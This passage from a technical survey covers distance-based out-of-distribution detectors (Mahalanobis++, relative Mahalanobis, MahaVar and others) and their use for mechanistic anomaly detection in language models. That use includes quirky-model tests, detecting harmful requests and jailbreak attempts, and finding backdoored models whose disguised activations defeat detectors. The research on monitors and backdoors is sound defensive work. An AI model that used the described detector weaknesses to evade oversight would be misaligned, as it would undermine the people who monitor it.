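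On the SwinV2-B, long activation vectors had large Mahalanobis distances and short ones had small distances, whether the input was in-distribution or OOD. Artificially lengthening the OOD vectors made them easier to detect, and shortening them made them harder to detect. A likely reason is that variation in length inflates the covariance along the directions of the class means, so a shortened vector looks like ordinary variation.

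Müller and Hein found pretrained models on which OOD inputs can have longer vectors than familiar inputs, whereas familiar inputs tended to have the longer vectors in Sun and colleagues' tests. Very simple images, such as a plain black square, often produce short vectors, which explains why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes miss them.

### Normalising before fitting

Mahalanobis++ adds one step, feature normalisation, to the standard detector. It applies this step to every activation vector before estimating the class means and shared covariance, and to the activation vector of each new input. The step requires no tuning and does not change the network.

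Normalisation lowered the variance score from 0.26 to 0.12 on the SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 on the DeiT3-B, and left it at 0.05 on the ViT-B/16. It also made false alarms less concentrated in particular classes. On the SwinV2-B, the detector wrongly rejected familiar images from 634 of ImageNet's thousand classes before normalisation and 728 after. Random rejections would cover about 900 classes, so some classes still fit the shared covariance much worse than others.

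The main test covered 44 ImageNet models and five OOD sets. The table gives the average FPR95 in per cent and also lists NINCO separately, because some of the other sets contain images of in-distribution classes.

| Method | All five OOD sets | NINCO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 42.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 49.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9 | 43.2 |
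| ViM | 41.9 | 54.9 |
| k-th-neighbour distance | 48.9 | 61.5 |
| Energy score | 53.0 | 58.6 |

Mahalanobis++ beat plain Mahalanobis distance on 41 of the 44 models and k-th-neighbour distance on all 44. The k-th-neighbour detector also normalises its vectors, so normalisation alone does not explain why Mahalanobis++ beat it. Mahalanobis++ lowered FPR95 by an average of 7.6 points relative to plain Mahalanobis distance. The average is 6.6 points without a contrastively trained ResNet-50, on which FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%.

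On NINCO, normalisation improved the SwinV2-B from 58.2% to 31.3%, matching the ViT-B/16 without normalisation. The ViT-B/16 got worse when normalised, rising to 35.7%. It is one of the three exceptions over the five sets, along with a larger ViT trained by the same recipe and an ordinary ResNet-50. The ViTs' feature lengths already fit the Gaussian model, so normalisation had little to correct and discarded some useful information.

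Normalisation also fixed the failures on simple artificial images. Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds and counted a failure when the detector accepted at least 10% of the images of one kind. Plain Mahalanobis distance failed on 5 kinds with a ConvNeXtV2, 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with a ViT pretrained by CLIP, a method that matches images with captions. Mahalanobis++ had no failures with any of these three models. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it lowered average FPR95 over eight networks from 52.5% to 44.1%, while neighbour distance averaged 50.9%.

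### What relative Mahalanobis distance cancels

Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes the score and leaves the activation vectors alone. It subtracts the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the familiar data, ignoring class labels:

R_k(x) = (x − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ_k) − (x − μ₀)ᵀ C₀⁻¹ (x − μ₀).

Here μ_k is the mean of class k, C is the shared covariance, and μ₀ and C₀ are the mean and covariance of the pooled data. The OOD score is the smallest R_k over all classes. Apart from constants, R_k compares the density of x under class k's Gaussian with its density under the pooled Gaussian.

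The subtraction is easiest to follow in whitened coordinates. The pooled covariance C₀ equals C plus the covariance of the class means. Whitening with C gives every direction a within-class variance of 1, and a rotation then makes the class means uncorrelated. If the class means have variance bᵢ in direction i, and tᵢ and mᵢ are the coordinates of the input and of the mean of class k, both measured from μ₀, then

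R_k(x) = Σᵢ [ (tᵢ − mᵢ)² − tᵢ² / (1 + bᵢ) ].

In a direction where the class means coincide, bᵢ and mᵢ are zero and the bracket is tᵢ² − tᵢ² = 0, so that direction contributes nothing, however far the input deviates along it. Where the class means are widely spread, bᵢ is large and most of the ordinary distance remains.

With CIFAR-10, the score therefore uses only the nine directions that the class means span, and with CIFAR-100 it uses at most 99. ImageNet's thousand class means can span all 768 dimensions of a ViT-B/16's feature space, in which case no direction cancels completely.

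Ren and colleagues simulated a case that favours relative Mahalanobis distance, in which OOD inputs differ from familiar ones only along a direction that also separates the classes. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 83.1%, and the relative version reached 100%. If the OOD signal lay only in directions shared by all classes, the subtraction would remove it. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that Mahalanobis distance detected house numbers well without the first nine directions, which suggests that this is a real risk for far OOD inputs.

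Fine-tuning on the familiar classes reduces the need for the correction. Ren and colleagues tested a pretrained ViT-B/16 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. Before fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 67.2% and the relative version 79.9%. After fine-tuning, the plain version reached 94.4% and the relative version 93.1%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leaves few features that do not help distinguish the classes.

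Longer training can also make plain Mahalanobis distance worse at detection. On a network trained from scratch to classify genomic sequences, its AUROC fell from 66.2% after 50,000 steps to 53.1% after 500,000, even though test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The AUROC of the relative version rose with accuracy to 69.0%.

Results on larger models are just as varied. Janiak and colleagues found that the relative version lowered average FPR95 from 56.5% to 36.7% on an EVA02 network that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet's thousand classes. On DINOv2, it did worse on all five OOD sets and raised the average from 33.8% to 41.4%. Müller and Hein found that subtraction helped slightly on unnormalised activations but made the average four points worse on normalised ones.

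### Two measurements of a model's geometry

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz looked for properties of the familiar data that predict how well Mahalanobis distance works on a given model. They released the study in October 2025 as *Dissecting Mahalanobis* and presented the final version, *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Classification accuracy and the average separation between familiar and OOD inputs along individual directions were both poor predictors. One version of the BEiTv2 network separated the two kinds of input more strongly than another version in many directions, yet its FPR95 was no better.

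The models also differed in which directions of the covariance matrix carried the useful signal. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the score with only the widest or only the narrowest directions. Some models came close to their best FPR95 with a few wide directions, while others needed most of them. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, did best mainly with the narrow ones. No fixed rule for discarding directions would therefore suit every model.

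Their prediction combines two measurements. **Local intrinsic dimension**, m, estimates how many directions the data occupy around each point. In m dimensions, the number of neighbours within radius r grows like r^m, so when m is high, most of a point's k nearest neighbours lie almost as far away as the k-th. If r_j(z) is the distance from z to its j-th neighbour, the estimate is

m(z) = −1 / [ (1/k) Σⱼ log( r_j(z) / r_k(z) ) ].

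For example, if the logarithms average −0.05, the estimate is 20. They used k = 50 and averaged over the data set.

**Within-class concentration**, |s|, measures how strongly the variation inside classes is concentrated along its main directions. It comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the shared covariance's eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest:

log λᵢ ≈ a + s·i.

A slope of size 0.01 means that each eigenvalue is about 1% smaller than the one before, so with 768 features the largest is about 2,100 times the smallest. The slope does not depend on overall scale, so |s| would stay the same if every class shrank to half its size around its mean. It therefore does not measure how tight the classes are compared with the gaps between them.

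Janiak and colleagues report in their conference slides that models with a lower product m|s| had lower FPR95, with a correlation of about 0.85 in magnitude across models. Their intuition is that the two quantities compensate for each other. When the data occupy few local directions, classes must be compact for OOD inputs to stand out, and when the data occupy many, OOD inputs have more ways to deviate. This explains why both quantities might matter, but not why a low product should improve detection.

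A second argument in the paper does better on that point. If δ is the input's deviation from the class mean, its squared Mahalanobis distance is exactly

‖δ‖² · Σᵢ pᵢ / λᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of ‖δ‖² that lies along direction i. The sum is the "stretch" that whitening applies, which is largest along the narrowest directions. When the eigenvalues fall steeply, familiar inputs with deviations of the same length can therefore get very different scores, and OOD inputs are harder to tell apart from them.

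### An adjustable normalisation

Janiak and colleagues also turned normalisation into a continuous setting:

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β.

Each vector keeps its direction, and its length becomes ‖z‖^(1−β). Setting β = 0 leaves the vectors unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. Two vectors of lengths 10 and 40 differ in length by a factor of 4 at β = 0, 2 at β = 0.5 and 16 at β = −1. At β = 2 the factor is 4 again, but the originally longer vector is now the shorter one.

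The best β varied widely between models and between OOD sets, so the method chooses β for each model using only familiar data. It tries values from −2 to 2, computes m|s| at each one, and looks for the clearest peak or trough away from the ends of the range. It usually picks a peak. This fits poorly with the explanation, because across models a low m|s| went with good detection. The paper acknowledges that a relationship between models need not hold within one model.

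The table gives the average FPR95 (%) over five OOD sets for the 12 models in the main comparison and the 21 in the full comparison.

| Models and detector | β = 0 | β = 1 | β chosen from familiar data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 models, Mahalanobis | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| 12 models, relative Mahalanobis | 37.2 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
| 21 models, Mahalanobis | 40.4 | 37.6 | 37.2 |
| 21 models, relative Mahalanobis | 38.3 | 37.5 | 37.3 |

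Ordinary normalisation accounts for most of the improvement, and choosing β adds less than a point. With plain Mahalanobis distance, the chosen β beat both fixed settings on ten of the 21 models, tied with the better setting on four and did worse than the better setting on seven. On a ViT-B/16 trained with the same recipe as Müller and Hein's exceptions, normalisation raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7%, and the chosen β brought it back down to 35.8%. On a large EVA02 network, however, the chosen β gave 40.2%, compared with 37.0% for unnormalised vectors.

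Choosing β instead of fixing it at 1 helped more on near OOD inputs than on far ones. According to the ICML slides, it lowered FPR95 over the 12 models from 59.0% to 57.8% on the two near OOD sets and from 20.6% to 20.2% on the three far ones. The slides also list three limits of the study: all the models are vision models with ImageNet as the familiar data, the chosen β is not the best one on every OOD set, and each model gets a single β for all kinds of OOD input.

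### Neural collapse and the distances to other classes

The detectors so far use only the distance to the nearest class, except the relative version, which also uses a pooled Gaussian. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) also uses the distances to all the other classes. Kim and Yoon base their argument on neural collapse, in which each class's activations gather around their mean late in training and the class means move towards equal distances from one another.

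Suppose the C class means are all a distance K apart and a familiar input lies exactly on its own class mean. Its squared distance is 0 to that mean and K² to each of the other C − 1. The variance of these C numbers is

K⁴ (C − 1) / C².

With ten classes and K² = 2, that is 0.36. An input equally far from every class mean has a variance of 0. MahaVar therefore subtracts a multiple of the variance from the usual score:

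min_c d_c(x) − α · Var_c[ d_c(x) ],

where d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c after feature normalisation. A high value is suspicious.

In the idealised Euclidean case, the variance has a simple meaning. For a vector z of length 1, measured from the overall mean, and class means of equal length R, it works out as

4R² ‖Pz‖² / (C − 1),

where P projects onto the directions that the class means span. The variance thus measures how much of the vector lies in those directions, much like ViM's residual in reverse. Kim and Yoon measured this share on 22 combinations of network and data set with at least as many features as classes, and on average it was larger for familiar inputs in every one.

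The table gives averages in per cent over three ImageNet networks and five OOD sets.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis | 80.2 | 62.9 |
| Mahalanobis with variance term | 86.8 | 52.3 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.8 | 47.4 |
| MahaVar (Mahalanobis++ with variance term) | 88.6 | 44.7 |
| Variance alone | 59.9 | 88.9 |
| k-th-neighbour distance | 83.4 | 63.1 |

The variance term adds much less once the vectors are normalised, and it is nearly useless by itself. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the FPR95 of Mahalanobis++ from 70.3% to 68.0%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the FPR95 from 49.6% to 45.6%, which only brought MahaVar level with neighbour distance (45.7%).

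The gain depends on the number of features. AUROC rose by 1.2 points on a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and on a Swin-B with 1,024, but by only 0.3 on a ViT-B/16 with 768. A thousand equally spaced class means need at least 999 dimensions. With fewer features than classes, the class means can span the whole space, in which case the projection no longer separates familiar from OOD inputs.

MahaVar also lacks one advantage of Mahalanobis++, which needs no tuning on OOD data. Kim and Yoon tuned MahaVar's α on validation images from OpenImage-O, one of the five OOD collections. Raising α from its best value of 0.05 to 0.2 on the ResNet-50 lowered AUROC on those images from 92.8% to 89.3%. On the same network, a version that uses a ratio and needs no α had an AUROC of 88.4%, slightly above the tuned version's 88.2%.

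### A covariance matrix that changes with each input

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, argue that unusual training images distort the covariance matrix, widening it in directions where OOD inputs may also lie. Their detector normalises each activation vector and adjusts the matrix separately for every new input:

1. Find the new vector's residual part, f_r, along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.
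2. Replace the shared covariance C with C − f_r f_rᵀ.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean with the new matrix.

The adjustment is meant to make the distance more sensitive along f_r. The algebra gives a different picture. If r is the difference between the input and a class mean, a standard identity for matrix inverses gives the new squared distance as

rᵀC⁻¹r − (f_rᵀC⁻¹r)² / (p − 1), where p = f_rᵀC⁻¹f_r.

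When p is below 1, the second term adds to the distance, as intended. But Guo and colleagues measured p on real inputs and found it far above 1, so the adjustment can only reduce the distance.

In an example with two whitened residual directions, the class mean lies at (8, 6) and two inputs lie at (10, 0) and (20, 0). Their ordinary squared distances from the mean are 40 and 180, but after the adjustment both are about 36. The score now depends almost entirely on the residual's direction rather than its length. This would explain why the paper's plots show less variation in familiar inputs' scores after calibration. The adjustment also discards a useful signal, because OOD inputs tended to have longer residuals in the same study.

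The table gives average FPR95 in per cent over six OOD sets, with ImageNet as the familiar data. DINO is a ViT trained without labels.

| Network | Mahalanobis | With calibration | k-th-neighbour distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT | 27.1 | 26.9 | 34.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 51.8 | 57.5 |
| SwinV2-B | 52.1 | 51.9 | 65.2 |
| DeiT | 73.9 | 68.3 | 76.2 |
| DINO | 39.3 | 38.2 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from the ResNet-50. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, calibration lowered FPR95 from 58.1% to 30.0% on a DenseNet and from 59.6% to 44.9% on a WideResNet.

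Some of these gains probably come from normalisation, which the plain Mahalanobis detector in the table lacks. Guo and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, but never tested Mahalanobis++, which uses normalised vectors with an unadjusted within-class covariance. On the ResNet-50, adjusting only the residual directions instead of all directions lowered FPR95 from 60.5% to 51.8%. On the ViT, the same restriction changed FPR95 by only 0.1 points.

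### Using several layers

All these detectors use only the last layer before the output. Lee and colleagues' original detector added up distances from several layers, and combining layers mattered more than the choice of score in Szyc and colleagues' tests. But it is hard to choose a weight for each layer without OOD examples, so *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) used a single layer.

*X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates importance weights for the layers of a pretrained transformer, combines the layers' activations in a weighted sum, and measures a single Mahalanobis distance on the result instead of adding up one distance per layer. The sum is practical in a standard ViT because every block produces vectors with the same number of features. In a ViT-B/16, a weighted sum of the 12 blocks' vectors still has 768 features, and its covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct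 entries. Joining the vectors end to end would give 9,216 features and about 42 million distinct entries. However, opposite deviations in two layers can cancel in a weighted sum of activations, which cannot happen when a detector adds up distances with positive weights.

Wei and colleagues report better detection than existing methods with and without fine-tuning, including on data sets where some classes have far fewer images than others. *TrustMix* (2026) keeps a separate distance for each block and likewise finds that intermediate layers improve the OOD signal in deeper networks. It uses all 12 blocks of a ViT-B/16 but only four points in a DenseNet-169.

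## Detecting anomalies in language-model activations

The detectors above look for unfamiliar images. A language model can be anomalous in a less visible way, by answering an ordinary-looking question through an unusual internal process. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. A model may predict that the cameras will keep showing the diamond because nobody will touch it, or because somebody will tamper with the cameras. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses the model's internal activity to try to distinguish such cases, and many of its methods are the distance scores described in earlier sections.

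### The first quirky models

To test a detector, researchers need models whose unusual behaviour they already know. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. In addition problems with Bob, for example, the model learns to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as "23 + 45 = 78".

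The detector learns only from Alice's easy questions, and then has to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones:

1. At each layer, train a probe, which is a linear classifier that reads the activation vector and predicts Alice's answer.
2. For each question, join the probe outputs from all layers into one vector.
3. Fit a Gaussian to these vectors for Alice's easy questions.
4. Score each new question by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean.

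The joined vector has only a few dozen features, so its covariance matrix is easy to estimate, but the detector loses any information in the activations that the probes do not pick up.

Mallen and colleagues tried seven kinds of probe, and the average AUROC ranged from 90% to 95%. Detection was nearly perfect on most tasks but weaker on capitals, book authors and the science questions of SciQ, where the models behaved much the same for Alice and Bob. Subtracting the diagonal from the covariance matrix, which an earlier study had found helpful, lowered the averages to between 88% and 91%. With one kind of probe, it lowered the AUROC from 99% to 71% on NLI, where the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

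### More names, harder questions

In these results, a detector can succeed just by noticing that the name Alice is missing, because all the reference data contain it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore uses 16 names paired with correct answers and 16 paired with answers from the faulty rule. The trusted reference data contain four of the names paired with correct answers and only the easiest quarter of the questions. The test data contain the twelve other names of each kind and only the hardest quarter. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

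The study fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and took features from several places:

- activations, mostly from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output;
- attribution, an estimate of how much the answer would change if each attention head produced its average output instead;
- probe shift, an estimate of how much such changes would harm a probe's predictions;
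- the features of a sparse autoencoder (Llama only).

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary. Its features are the weights on these directions, and nearly all are zero for any one input.

Johnston and colleagues scored the autoencoder features in two ways. The first is a Mahalanobis distance that treats features as independent, so it uses their variances and ignores their covariances. The second counts the features that are active for the new input but were never active in the trusted data. Both avoid a full covariance matrix, which would have 134 million distinct entries for a dictionary of 16,384 directions. The count also handles features that are always zero in the trusted data, for which the Mahalanobis distance would divide by a variance of zero.

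The table gives AUROC in per cent, with scores combined across layers. Full Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor (LOF) both use ordinary activations. LOF compares a point's isolation with that of its neighbours.

| Task | Mistral, LOF | Llama, LOF | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, autoencoder, independent features | Llama, autoencoder, count of new features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
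| Addition | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Subtraction | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Multiplication | 99.3 | 91.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Modular addition | 99.9 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 98.3 | 98.6 |
| Squaring | – | 91.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| City population | 98.7 | 58.1 | 49.1 | 48.6 | 48.1 |
| City hemisphere | 84.6 | 58.3 | 51.7 | 50.8 | 50.1 |
| NLI | 51.3 | 55.8 | 53.2 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
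| Review sentiment | 65.8 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| SciQ | 61.9 | 57.2 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 45.5 |
| Average | 84.6 | 76.2 | 74.1 | 72.9 | 73.7 |

Full Mahalanobis distance averaged 81.6% on Mistral. In an earlier report on the same model, EleutherAI's *mad research update*, it scored 87.1%, ahead of the local outlier factor at 84.6%. The ranking differs between the two reports, and the differences are too small to show which score is better.

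The earlier report is also the only one to give a figure for Mahalanobis distance along just the top principal components, which was 79.6%. Dropping the narrow directions lowered the figure by 7.5 points, so on average they carried useful signal. The trusted sets were small compared with the number of features, the situation in which Mahalanobis distance collapsed in the Wrocław simulation, but if noise in the narrow directions had been the main problem here, dropping them should have raised the figure.

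#### Where every score failed

On Llama, detection was close to perfect for arithmetic and close to chance for the other five tasks. Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two sets of names on NLI, SciQ and hemisphere questions, so those three failures are unsurprising. Detection also failed on population and sentiment, where Llama had learned to behave differently. On population, no score exceeded 58.1% when combined across layers, even one that had access to unlabelled test data.

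No score worked well on SciQ with Mistral either, where the best reached 64.2%. Over 99% of the trusted SciQ statements were true, and over 99% of the test statements were false. Such a shift does not always prevent detection, since the population questions had a similar shift and the local outlier factor still reached 98.7% on Mistral.

The choice of distance made little difference to which tasks were hard. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the autoencoder count. A simple property of the activations predicted success much better:

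S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr Σ,

where μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and tr Σ is the total variance of both groups together. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that did well with S below 0.01, and few that did badly with S above 0.1. This is slightly surprising, since S ignores the direction of the gap and Mahalanobis distance depends on it heavily.

EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that this separation was smaller in Llama than in Mistral, although Llama's behaviour was still unmistakably quirky. A model's activations can therefore stay close together even when it behaves in two clearly different ways.

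Attribution features sometimes worked where activations did not. On NLI with Mistral, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 51.3% on activations and 95.7% on attribution. But attribution was slightly worse than activations on Llama, and simply combining the two did not help.

### Huge coordinates, common directions and token position

Language-model activations take enormous values in a few coordinates, which matters for distances. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found these "massive activations" in a handful of fixed coordinates. In LLaMA2-13B they occur in coordinates 2100 and 4743, and only at the first token (a word or piece of a word). In LLaMA2-7B they also occur at the first full stop or line break. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes the values as nearly constant across inputs. Replacing them with their averages does little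 harm to the model, but setting them to zero ruins it.

Suppose 4,096 independent features have mean 0 and variance 1, and one further coordinate always equals 1,000. The extra coordinate doesn't affect Euclidean distance, because it cancels in every difference. But it raises the cosine similarity between two unrelated inputs from about 0 to 0.996. Feature normalisation also stops working, because the large coordinate gives every vector almost the same length, so dividing by length is almost the same as dividing by a constant.

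Now suppose the coordinate equals 1,000 in 1% of the reference vectors and 0 in the rest. Vectors from different groups are at least 1,000 apart, compared with about 90 within a group, so Euclidean distance to the mean flags every member of the small group. Mahalanobis distance can miss anomalies in this coordinate, which now has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 99.5. An anomalous value of 50 is only 0.4 standard deviations from the mean.

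Token position alone can produce such mixtures of huge and ordinary activation values. *House of Cards* (2024) found that in Mistral-7B, the huge values appeared at the first full stop when the text had no beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Adding a BOS token at the start moved them to that token, while inserting it after the full stop made them appear at both. A detector that uses the last token of each text could therefore get huge values from a one-sentence text and ordinary ones from a longer text. Using the same kind of token and the same prompt format for every text avoids most of this variation.

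Massive activations remain a problem in newer models. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found them to be pervasive and traced their onset to a single coordinate at the input of one block, whose position is fixed for each model.

The second peculiarity is strong correlation, and there is a direct measurement of what it costs. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted a Gaussian to RoBERTa's activations for the words of 1,000 ordinary sentences. They then tested how often the less acceptable of two sentences got the more suspicious score:

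| Covariance matrix | Equivalent distance | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same variance in every direction | Euclidean | 75.2% |
| Separate variances, no correlations | Standardised Euclidean | 75.5% |
| Full | Mahalanobis | 83.0% |

Correcting the scale of each feature gained almost nothing, while accounting for correlations gained 7.5 points. (The sentences supplied about 15,000 word vectors for 768 features, so estimation error was small.)

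Even the full version partly measures word frequency. In the lower layers, common words lay near the centre of the Gaussian and rare words far from it, so a normal sentence with unusual vocabulary would look anomalous. The effect faded towards the upper layers.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how the last token's activation changes from one layer to the next, h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ, instead of the activation at each layer. It scores this change by its standardised Euclidean distance from the mean, because the clearest anomalies appeared in coordinates that normally vary little. Taking differences should also remove most of the massive activations, because they stay largely constant through the middle layers.

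### Sparse-autoencoder distances on safety data

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested autoencoder features on the more practical task of detecting harmful requests, hateful text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They treated these as anomalies relative to a reference set of about 206,000 harmless examples, and read the activations at the last token of the model's response.

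The simpler detector clusters the harmless examples by their autoencoder features. It keeps only the most frequently active features, finds the cluster centre closest to a new input, and sums the absolute differences between the two. A second version learns a separate selection of features for each cluster and scores how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the input. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the three kinds of anomaly.

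| Model | Mahalanobis, activations | Most frequent autoencoder features | Learned selection per cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 75.6 | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| Ministral 8B | 89.2 | 91.4 | 89.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.3 | 93.7 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.4 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 84.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 90.1 | 85.6 | 90.4 |

Over the five larger models, the two autoencoder methods averaged 90.4% and 90.9%, compared with 89.3% for plain Mahalanobis distance. Most of that small lead comes from GPT-oss. A mixture of Gaussians fitted to ordinary activations reached 90.3%, so the autoencoder is not essential. Euclidean distance to the nearest cluster centre scored only 80.6%, even on autoencoder features.

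Chen and colleagues measured how many principal directions carry 90% of the variance. For Llama 3 8B, 72 directions were enough for all 16,384 autoencoder features together. When they analyzed each cluster separately, using only its most active features, the median was 22 directions. Because so few directions carry most of the variance, distance-based detection can work in such a large space.

The detectors would be less effective in use than their AUROC figures suggest. With the threshold set to accept 95% of harmless inputs, the Mahalanobis distance detector also accepted 36% to 74% of the harmful ones, depending on the model. A classifier trained on labelled harmful examples had an AUROC of at least 97% on every model.

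### Neighbour distance on text embeddings

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so neighbour distance is easy to apply. Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*, tested neighbour distance on Sentence-BERT embeddings by leaving some classes out of the reference set and using them as OOD inputs. The table gives AUROC in per cent, using the distance to the single nearest neighbour as the score.

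| Familiar data | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newsgroup posts, half the topics, no fine-tuning | 69.1 | 58.8 |
| Newsgroup posts, half the topics, fine-tuned | 81.4 | 73.2 |
| Banking questions, half the classes, fine-tuned | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150), fine-tuned | 97.9 | 97.8 |

The two distances perform equally well on short, narrowly defined requests, but neighbour distance is clearly better on the newsgroup posts, probably because a single Gaussian fits long, varied posts on one topic poorly. The paper's own method, which reconstructs each text from a few learned cluster centres, reached 72.5% on the posts without fine-tuning, but its lead over neighbour distance mostly disappeared after fine-tuning. It was about eleven times faster than neighbour search on CLINC150.

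Two benchmarks from 2025 confirm that neighbour distance is a sensible default, but its performance varies widely between datasets. *Text-ADBench* tested many detectors on embeddings from large language models, using eight datasets. Neighbour distance had the best average score, but no detector was best on every dataset, and detectors based on deep learning had no advantage over simple ones. In *TAD-Bench*, neighbour distance on one model's embeddings scored from 0.32 to 0.90 across six datasets. Hubs, which are common in text embeddings, may explain some of this variation, but neither benchmark isolates their effect.

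### Unusual topics and unusual processes

A distance combines every kind of deviation into one number. Suppose an unfamiliar topic moves an activation vector by 3 along one direction, an unusual process moves it by 3 along another, and familiar data have variance 1 along both. Each shift adds 9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the score is the same whichever one occurred. Adding reference texts on many more topics might raise the variance along the first direction to 9. The topic shift would then add only 1, while the process shift would still add 9. This reduces the effect of a topic shift only for topics the reference set covers.

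Chen and colleagues extended their test with two kinds of harmless text on topics missing from the reference set, and counted both as normal. The AUROC of their simpler detector fell to between 26.5% and 75.0%, and was below chance on three of the six models. On those three, the detector generally rated the unfamiliar harmless text as more suspicious than harmful text.

They fixed this by using labels for 1% of the harmful and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless inputs to rescale the scores separately in each cluster. AUROC rose to at least 96% on every model. The rescaling worked because harmful and unfamiliar harmless inputs mostly fell into different clusters, so it amounts to learning which regions of activation space tend to be harmful. A new kind of attack that landed in a harmless region would get a lower score than it would without rescaling.

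The opposite error occurs when an input from an unfamiliar class resembles familiar text. In Gulati and colleagues' newsgroup data, the familiar classes included a for-sale group, and the OOD classes included a medical group. A post in the medical group offering second-hand amplifier boards was scored as less anomalous (0.20) than a post in the for-sale group seeking beekeeping equipment (0.44).

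The quirky models were meant to isolate differences in how a model reaches its answer, since Alice and Bob get the same questions, but some results suggest that the detectors respond to the names. Mistral barely learned the faulty rule for modular addition, yet the local outlier factor separated Alice's prompts from Bob's with an AUROC of 99.9%. Mahalanobis distance also did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer than on those where they differ (82.8% against 79.0% on Mistral). A faulty rule can give a right answer, so the detector may still be responding to the process, but it is clearly not a test for wrong answers.

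Distance-based scores can miss anomalies that affect the model's word probabilities. Li and colleagues compared sentences such as "Prosecutors accuse defendants" with less plausible ones such as "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs". The Gaussian score identified the implausible sentence 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing, while RoBERTa's word probabilities identified it 93.9% of the time.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions instead of activation distance. Influence functions estimate how training examples affect a model's output, and the method uses them to test whether trusted examples can account for the model's behaviour on a new input. On language models with backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour), its AUROC was consistently above 98%, even when the attacker had disguised the activations well enough to defeat detectors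 that rely on them.

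## Why benchmark rankings of distance measures disagree

Tests of the same distance measures often produce opposite rankings. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues' neighbour detector clearly beat a Mahalanobis detector, while Müller and Hein's normalised Mahalanobis detector beat neighbour distance on every network they tried. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a larger benchmark, compared about 40 methods and found no single winner. Some of the disagreement is due to chance, but much of it comes from differences between the tests.

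### Twenty-two detectors under controlled changes

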